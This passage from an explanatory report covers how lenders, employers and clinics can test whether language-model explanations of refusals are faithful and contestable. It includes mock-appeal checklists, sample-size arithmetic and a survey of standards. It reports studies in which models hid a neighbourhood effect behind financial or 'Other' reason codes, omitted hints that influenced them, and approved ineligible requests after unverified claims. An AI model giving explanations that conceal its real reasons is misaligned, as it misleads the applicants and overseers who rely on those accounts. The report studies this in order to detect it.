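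A different provider's model is usually the weakest comparison, because a different decision may only mean that the model is worse at judging loans. The comparison would count if the lender had tested both models, found them equally good and chosen the cheaper one.

### Wrong facts and overlooked facts

An applicant can challenge a refusal more easily when it rests on a wrong fact. Suppose a lender refuses a loan, and one of the two missed payments on the applicant's file belongs to another customer with the same name. If the model would approve the corrected file, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend showing people the data used about them and letting them query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs.

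A language model may summarise a correct file wrongly, for example by describing the applicant as a freelancer when he now has a permanent job, so he needs to see the summary as well as the data. The lender should also run the original and corrected files repeatedly and compare their refusal rates.

The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the decision left out. The applicant might have a letter from his employer confirming that it paid his wages late in March, which is why he missed the payments. The paper proves that with ideal models, considering more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real models aren't ideal, so this proof gives the lender a reason to consider the letter but doesn't guarantee a better result. The burden also shifts to the applicant, who must explain why the letter makes him more likely to repay than the lender thought.

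A conventional credit scorer may have no field for such a letter, but an officer can add it to a language model's input. The officer should verify the letter first, because Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Follow-Up Effect* that several models were more likely to approve ineligible requests when an unverified claim arrived as a separate message.

### When counterfactuals do support a challenge

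Huang and Grote set a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues. They ask whether the evidence shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, and they apply a separate, stricter test for overturning the decision. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. The applicant who would have been approved for 1,382 might get his file reopened without showing that the refusal was wrong.

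Counterfactuals help most with discrimination claims. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To challenge a rejection, he would need to show that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would also need to link his score to his condition and show that the condition did not affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him show the latter. A counterfactual may be enough by itself if it shows that changing only an applicant's race would change the result.

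Counterfactuals can also reveal that a generally sound pattern doesn't fit a particular person. In an invented example, a model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegans often lack iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation helps him only if he or an adviser knows enough medicine to see that the pattern doesn't apply to him. For simple data errors, showing people their records works better than giving them counterfactuals, which are inefficient.

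Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so a lender could choose one that protects itself. "We would have approved you with lower debts" might be true even if a different postcode would also have led to approval. Some discrimination appears only when factors combine. For example, a Black woman might have got an interview if she were a white man, but not if she were a white woman or a Black man. If n factors can each change in one way, an employer has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test. Five factors give 31 combinations, which takes 620 runs if the employer tests each one 20 times on a language model.

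Huang and Grote would let affected people choose a limited number of queries, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The limit protects privacy and makes it harder to copy the model. For a language model, each query should cover repeated runs, or people could use up their queries measuring random variation.

### A legal justification as the alternative

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that refused borrowers need a legal justification more than a technical account of the model. Górski separates how someone reaches a decision from how they defend it. People expect a judge to state the facts, cite the relevant provisions and connect them in a logical argument, not to disclose which neurons fired during deliberation. A Polish court that consults an expert cannot simply say that the expert decided the case, and Górski would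 hold a bank that uses a credit score to a similar standard.

An applicant who is told "Our policy excludes anyone with two missed payments in six months, and you missed two in March" can check the facts and dispute the rule. A list of numerical weights gives him much less to check or dispute. Górski cites research in which people were unsure how to interpret a text with its influential passages highlighted. This is a good reason to include a justification, though the paper does not test whether receiving one helps people win appeals.

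A justification written after a decision can hide the real cause. For example, a letter citing only the applicant's missed payments would hide the effect of their postcode.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations and made a second version of each, changing only two facts about the neighbourhood to match a mostly white area nearby. Three of the four small open models they tested refused the original version more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions.

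The models had to choose reasons from nine standard codes, such as credit history or debt-to-income ratio. None covers the neighbourhood, so a model could give only a financial or administrative reason, or "Other". Instructions to avoid bias widened the gap in the use of "Other", a code that gives an applicant almost nothing to dispute. The prompts stated each area's minority share outright, so the effects may differ in size in other systems, but a fixed list of codes could hide a cause there too.

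*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model refused a loan application full of grammatical errors, saying that the credit score was too low, but approved a version with the same finances in flawless English. The two decisions could have differed by chance, but the stated reason would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only the refusal.

Górski accepts that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications, and suggests supporting them with logical rules about credit. Such rules could catch a letter that misstates the lender's policy, but not one that states the policy correctly when the refusal had another cause.

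A policy that requires refusal makes the model's real reason irrelevant only if the lender applies the policy to everyone. If people with the same missed payments get loans in other postcodes, the policy doesn't explain why this applicant was treated differently. If the policy allows an officer to refuse but doesn't require it, approval would be equally consistent with the policy. The lender can test whether postcode affects the decision by running files with the same payment history and different postcodes. The reruns of this applicant's file already suggest that it does.

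The applicant therefore needs a justification he can dispute and evidence that the lender actually applied it, as the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling requires for automated decisions.

### A checklist for a mock appeal

The lender can find out whether its letters support a challenge by staging appeals with volunteers before it relies on them with real applicants.

1. Choose past applications on which senior officers agree, without seeing the model's output. Prepare mock refusals, some correct and some wrong.
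2. Give each wrong refusal one known fault, such as a false fact in the file, a mistake in the model's summary, a missing document or the use of a forbidden factor.
3. Recruit people who resemble real applicants, and give them the documents an applicant would have. Send half of them the full letter and the other half a bare refusal.
4. Ask them whether they would appeal, what they think is wrong and what evidence they have. Give some of them an adviser to see how much difference it makes.
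5. Let them request a limited number of changes to the file. Run each version repeatedly and give them the counts.
6. Check any new fact before a reviewer or a model takes it into account.
7. Assign the review to an officer who did not make the original decision and doesn't know which files contain faults. Record whether each appeal reopened the case, reversed the refusal or did neither.
8. Include appeals that offer nothing new. If the review just runs the model again, random variation could look like a successful challenge.
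9. For each kind of fault, report how many wrong refusals the participants identified and how many the officer reversed for the right reason. Report separately how many correct refusals the officer reversed by mistake.
10. If participants find the false facts but miss the forbidden factor, change the letter and test it again on new files.

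## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for each use

Suppose most volunteers in the mock appeals find the faults the lender planted in their refusals. The lender now has evidence about its own letters, but only for people like the volunteers and for one version of the model. This evidence is not enough for the employer or the clinic, although they use the same model and the provider might want to quote the result to them. A volunteer who spots a false payment record has not shown that a job candidate could detect the effect of a career gap. Nor does the result help a nurse decide whether to believe that a patient has no warning signs.

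The study of 18 models found that explanations helped far more in predicting answers about diabetes than about moral dilemmas. Changing the system can also make explanations less faithful, even on the same task.

### How compression affects explanations

Companies often compress a model through quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's numerical settings less precisely. A lender that runs a downloadable model might do this to use cheaper hardware. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared six open models with their quantized versions. One of their tests planted hints and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it left out a hint that had influenced the model.

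On average, the faithfulness of the models' written explanations fell by only 3.9%. In a separate trial with 48 people, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%. But some versions changed far more than the average, as these faithfulness rates from the planted-hint test show:

| Model | Version | Comparing two sentences | Checking health claims | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
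| Qwen2.5 14B | Full precision | 90.0% | 94.3% | 88.8% |
| | 8-bit (GPTQ method) | 92.0% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| | 4-bit (GPTQ method) | 41.8% | 49.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Full precision | 52.6% | 84.3% | 61.6% |
| | 4-bit (bitsandbytes method) | 56.6% | 64.0% | 69.6% |

When the 4-bit Qwen model compared sentences, its faithfulness rate fell by more than half while its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 78.5%, so a check of accuracy alone could have missed the problem. The Llama result shows the risk of relying on evidence from another use. Compression made Llama's explanations somewhat more faithful on two tasks but much less faithful on health claims, so a clinic that relied on the first two results would have chosen the version that was less faithful on health claims.

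The collapse in Qwen's score comes from one compressed version, and a second measure of faithfulness did not confirm it. On that measure, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, the score improved slightly on two of the three tasks. The compressed model may also have followed more hints, which would lower its score on the first measure even if it was no worse at disclosing them. All six models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that a deployer has to test the version it will use.

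The lender should also compare the versions case by case. Across the compressed models, an average of 8.5% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful and 4.7% went the other way. The overall rate of faithful explanations fell by only about four percentage points, but more than 13% of explanations changed status. Wang and colleagues also found that three AI judges' ratings had no statistically significant correlation with people's, so the lender shouldn't replace its reader trials with AI ratings after a change like this.

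### Languages

Suppose the lender starts accepting applications in Polish. If it only translates its finished English letters, the original evidence of faithfulness still applies as long as the translation is accurate, so the lender mainly needs to check the translation and test it with Polish readers. If the model reads Polish bank statements, it may misread a payment it would have understood in English. If the model also writes its reasons in Polish, they may differ from those it would have given in English.

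The lender can test this by having a professional translate 60 English applications into Polish and running both versions of each file repeatedly. It should compare the refusal rates, then check whether removing the stated reason has the same effect in both languages. Comparing two sets of English runs will show how much of any difference could be random variation. Translated files are a little artificial, so the lender should add real Polish applications once it has some.

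### Groups of people

Explanations may also be less reliable for some groups of applicants than for others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications on this problem and cite work by Begley and colleagues that found systematically lower explanation quality for demographic minorities. They propose that people with the same relevant facts should get the same explanations whatever group they belong to:

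P(E | relevant facts, group a) = P(E | relevant facts, group b)

E is the explanation, and P is the probability of each explanation the system could give. In the example, a system approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, but it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. Because both applicants are approved, checking only the outcomes would not reveal this difference in treatment.

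The condition is useful for finding unequal treatment, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. If a model weighs debt differently for the two applicants, a faithful explanation will differ and break the condition, while a false explanation that gives everyone the same reasons will meet it. The lender should therefore report how often explanations are misleading in each group, as well as whether the stated reasons differ.

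Popoola and Sheppard also argue that explanation methods applied from outside a model can never certify that it treats groups fairly, because records of past decisions don't show what would have happened if someone had belonged to another group. The lender is somewhat better placed because it can change a detail in a file and run the model again. But changing a name doesn't change other details in the file that may go with it, such as a school or postcode, so these tests can reveal unequal treatment more easily than rule it out.

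A faithful explanation may still be harder for some people to use than for others. The survey calls equal ability to understand and act on explanations "epistemic fairness", and says that no existing metric measures it. The lender can measure it roughly in the mock appeals by comparing how many wrongly refused people in each group found the fault.

### When to test again

Financial supervisors often require firms to follow a set process when they change a model. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), points out that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, since some models update automatically as new data arrive. A deployer should therefore list in advance the changes that will trigger a new test.

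| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or compression | The provider replaces the version the lender uses | Everything, using the same cases as before plus some new ones |
| Instructions | The lender tells the model to treat missed payments as a serious warning | Stated reasons and hidden factors; reader trials if the explanations look different |
| Sources | The clinic revises its guideline on persistent coughs | Whether labels follow the new guideline, and whether citations are correct |
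| Language | The employer starts accepting CVs in Polish | Everything, using cases in that language |
| Audience | The clinic shows patients an explanation it wrote for nurses | Reader trials; faithfulness too if anyone rewrites the text |

The lender can run a small, fixed set of files through a hosted model every week to detect unannounced changes. If the refusal rates shift by more than they usually do between runs, the lender should stop relying on its old evidence until it knows why. Stable refusal rates are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the explanations could get worse while the recommendations stay the same.

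### How many cases are enough

Suppose the lender checks 60 explanations and finds none that are misleading. The true rate could still be above zero, because a lender can miss a rare failure by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 cases the bound is 4.9%. A convenient approximation is 3/n, which gives 5%.

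| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the lender refuses 2,000 people a year, a failure rate of 5% would mean 100 misleading letters, and a rate of 1% would mean 20. A hundred might be tolerable if an officer catches most of them, but less so if false reasons stop wrongly refused applicants from appealing. The clinic would probably want a lower maximum failure rate for a statement such as "no warning signs", because a nurse who believes it may leave a seriously ill patient in the routine queue.

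A test of 60 cases is also fairly easy to pass without a failure. A system that misleads one reader in 50 would do so about 30% of the time. If the lender finds one failure in 60 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 7.7%, and it would need 93 cases with only one failure to bring the bound back to 5%. The lender should set the number of cases before it starts and must not keep adding cases until the result looks acceptable.

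The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent and that the lender picked them at random from the use in question. Running three files 20 times each gives 60 results but not 60 independent cases. If every run of a file had the same outcome, the lender would have only three cases, and the upper bound would be 63%. Repeated runs help the lender decide whether one explanation is true, but the lender needs files from more applicants to learn how often explanations are false.

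The check can also miss failures. If a reviewer notices only half of the misleading explanations, finding none in 60 cases gives an upper bound of nearly 10% on their true rate. The lender can estimate how many failures a reviewer misses by including some explanations it knows are false.

Comparing groups takes much larger samples. The lender would need roughly 430 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%. A finding of "no significant difference" between two groups of 30 therefore gives a regulator almost no evidence about whether the failure rates differ.

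### When a pooled rate hides a failing use

A provider might test 60 explanations from each of the three deployers and report nine failures in 180 cases, a rate of 5%. Suppose all nine come from the clinic:

| Use | Failures | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| Employer | 0 | 60 | 0% |
| Clinic | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| All three | 9 | 180 | 5% |

The 95% Wilson interval for the clinic's failure rate is about 8% to 26%. The interval for the pooled rate is about 3% to 9%, which excludes the 15% observed at the clinic. If all three uses had the same underlying failure rate, the chance of all nine failures falling in a single use would be less than one in 6,000.

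Adding easy cases lowers the pooled failure rate further. If the provider had also tested 1,000 loan explanations and found no failures, it could pool them with the clinic's 60 and report a failure rate of 0.8%, even though the clinic's rate was still 15%. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, but the average would not apply to the clinic however large the sample was.

The same thing can happen within one deployer. If only six of the lender's 60 cases were in Polish, finding no failures would still leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate for Polish applicants. Testing every combination of use, language and group soon becomes impractical, since three uses in four languages would already take 720 cases at 60 each. The lender should test separate samples for the combinations where a failure would do most harm or seems most likely, and list the rest as untested.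 When one of many small groups looks bad, the lender should test that group again with new cases, because some groups will look bad by chance.

### What the standards specify

Deployers might hope that an official standard would tell them how low the failure rate has to be. The best-known American guidance does not. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that an explainable system should:

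- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- give explanations that their intended readers can understand;
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident.

The principle of correct explanations, which NIST calls explanation accuracy, is close to faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision and note that researchers were still developing ways to measure it. They deliberately allow different measures and set no minimum score. Evaluators can also apply the last principle. If the clinic tested its system only on letters about adults, the system should send any letter about a child to the nurse without labelling it.

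International guidance is newer and more detailed. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) contains a "non-exhaustive taxonomy" of explanation methods, with clauses on evaluating them and on re-evaluation later in a system's life. Its stated scope is to describe methods and help people choose among them, with no mention of a pass mark.

The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 defines "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions, which is much like the prediction tests described earlier. But the draft also counts a justification as an explanation, even if the reasons given played no part in the decision. A letter could therefore meet the draft's definition of an explanation and fail the European requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

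The European standards for the AI Act are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first in July, a standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers matters such as governance and documentation, so a certificate could show that a provider has a sound process for correcting faults without showing that any given explanation is true.

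Other parts are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on logging, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) both went out for comment in May. A draft on human oversight followed, and its public enquiry ends on 7 October, according to the German standards body's listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The Serbian listing, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows that this part had a wider title in March, "Transparency and human oversight". A deployer therefore shouldn't count on its final text to set rules for explanations.

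Pérez-Cruz and colleagues come closest to addressing the lender's problem, although these are their own views, not the official position of the BIS. They argue that explainability is a matter of degree and that the acceptable level depends on the context and on who is assessing it, but they set no numerical threshold. Supervisors could require each firm to set its own standard for each use, with stricter standards where decisions affect customers or errors could have serious consequences.

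They would also let firms use a complex model that falls slightly short of the standard if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. Firms would then need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to shut the model down quickly. This is reasonable for a bank's internal forecasts. It is less convincing for loan refusals, because better average performance does not give refused applicants reasons they can dispute, and European law still requires an explanation.

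### A template for the evaluation report

There is no official pass mark, so a deployer has to state what it tested and defend its own standard. An evaluation report needs six entries: the claim, the system version, the tests, the results for each use, the known failures, and who may rely on the explanations and for what purpose. The claim should be narrow enough for a test to prove it false. "Our explanations are faithful" is too vague because it leaves out which explanations are meant and how often they are faithful.

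In this invented report, the lender decided before testing that a change to a file would count as having an effect if it led to at least eight fewer refusals in 20 runs. Chance alone would produce a drop that large in fewer than one file in 100.

| Entry | The lender's report |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the model recommends refusing a personal loan application in English, the main reason in the letter made that recommendation more likely. The lender does not claim that the letter includes every influence. |
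| System version | The provider's model version of 2 September 2026, uncompressed, with default settings; version 14 of the lender's instructions; the credit policy of April 2026. |
| Tests | 60 refusals picked at random, one per applicant. The lender ran each file 20 times unchanged, 20 times without the stated reason and 20 times with another postcode. It also held a trial with officers and mock appeals with volunteers. |
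| Results by use | *Personal loans, English:* removing the stated reason had an effect in 57 of 60 files, a failure rate of 5% (95% interval 2% to 14%). Changing the postcode had an effect in 12 of 60, or 20% (12% to 32%). Officers rejected 18 of 40 wrong recommendations when they saw the reasons and 19 of 40 when they didn't. Volunteers found a false fact in 22 of 30 mock refusals. *Personal loans, Polish:* six files, too few to support the claim. *Business loans:* not tested. |
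| Known failures | No letter mentioned the postcode. Volunteers identified it as the cause in only one of 30 mock refusals. The reasons did not help officers catch wrong recommendations. |
| Who may rely on it for what | Officers may use the stated reason as a point to check in the file. Auditors may use it to choose files for investigation. The lender may give it to an applicant as a cause only after testing that applicant's file. Nobody may cite it as evidence that a refusal was correct or that the postcode had no effect. All of this lapses if the system version changes. |

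The tests took 3,600 runs, which is practical for a periodic evaluation. The 57 successes support the narrow claim fairly well. But if the lender had reported only those successes, a regulator would not have known that the postcode mattered in about a fifth of the files.

The postcode result also matters for applications outside the sample. If the lender refused 2,000 people while using this version, the interval suggests that the postcode may have affected between 240 and 640 of the recommendations. Officers should decide those applications again without seeing the model's recommendation, and the lender can find them only by testing the other files or reviewing them all. The lender should also remove the postcode from the model's input. Because this changes the system, and the address may still appear on a bank statement, the lender has to repeat the tests before it relies on the explanations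 again.

The employer can reuse the template and perhaps the test software, but none of the results. It would write a claim about shortlists, vary career gaps and names instead of missed payments and postcodes, and collect its own cases.

### Common minimum standards or rules for each sector

A common standard would have advantages. Because the three deployers use the same model, its provider could supply much of the technical evidence once, in one format. Auditors could compare reports across companies. CEN-CENELEC argue that harmonised standards give companies legal certainty and help turn regulation into usable engineering practice. A common standard would matter most where supervision is weakest. The lender already answers to a financial supervisor and the clinic to a health inspectorate, but an employer may hear from an equality body only after a candidate complains.

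The case for sector rules is that people in different sectors use explanations for different purposes and suffer different harms when the explanations are wrong. A nurse can check a quotation against a referral letter in seconds, but an employer has no firm standard for judging who deserved an interview. Specialists in each sector are better placed to say which errors matter and who can judge them.

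Sector rules can also differ widely, even within finance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared how supervisors treat models that banks buy from other companies. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates said that banks must not consider such a model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. A strict reading would rule out almost any third-party language model. American guidance from 2011 let banks rely more on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs, and Japan's principles accepted validation based on the best available information. A provider selling to banks in all three countries would face three different standards of evidence for the same model.

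A single numerical threshold for every sector would be premature. Two measures of faithfulness moved in opposite directions for the compressed Qwen model, and simulatability scores depend on which predictor is used. A company that had to reach a fixed score could choose whichever measure and predictor gave it the highest score.

It is better to make the reporting requirements the same for every sector and let each sector set its own limits. Every deployer would report the system version, how it chose its cases, the failures for each use and language, and at least one test for a factor that the explanations don't mention. Each sector's supervisor would decide which failures count and how many are tolerable. For reasons that an officer checks before sending a letter, a financial supervisor might accept an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, which would require at least 60 cases without a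 failure. A health inspectorate might insist on 1% for the statement that a patient has no warning signs, so a clinic would need about 300 such cases.
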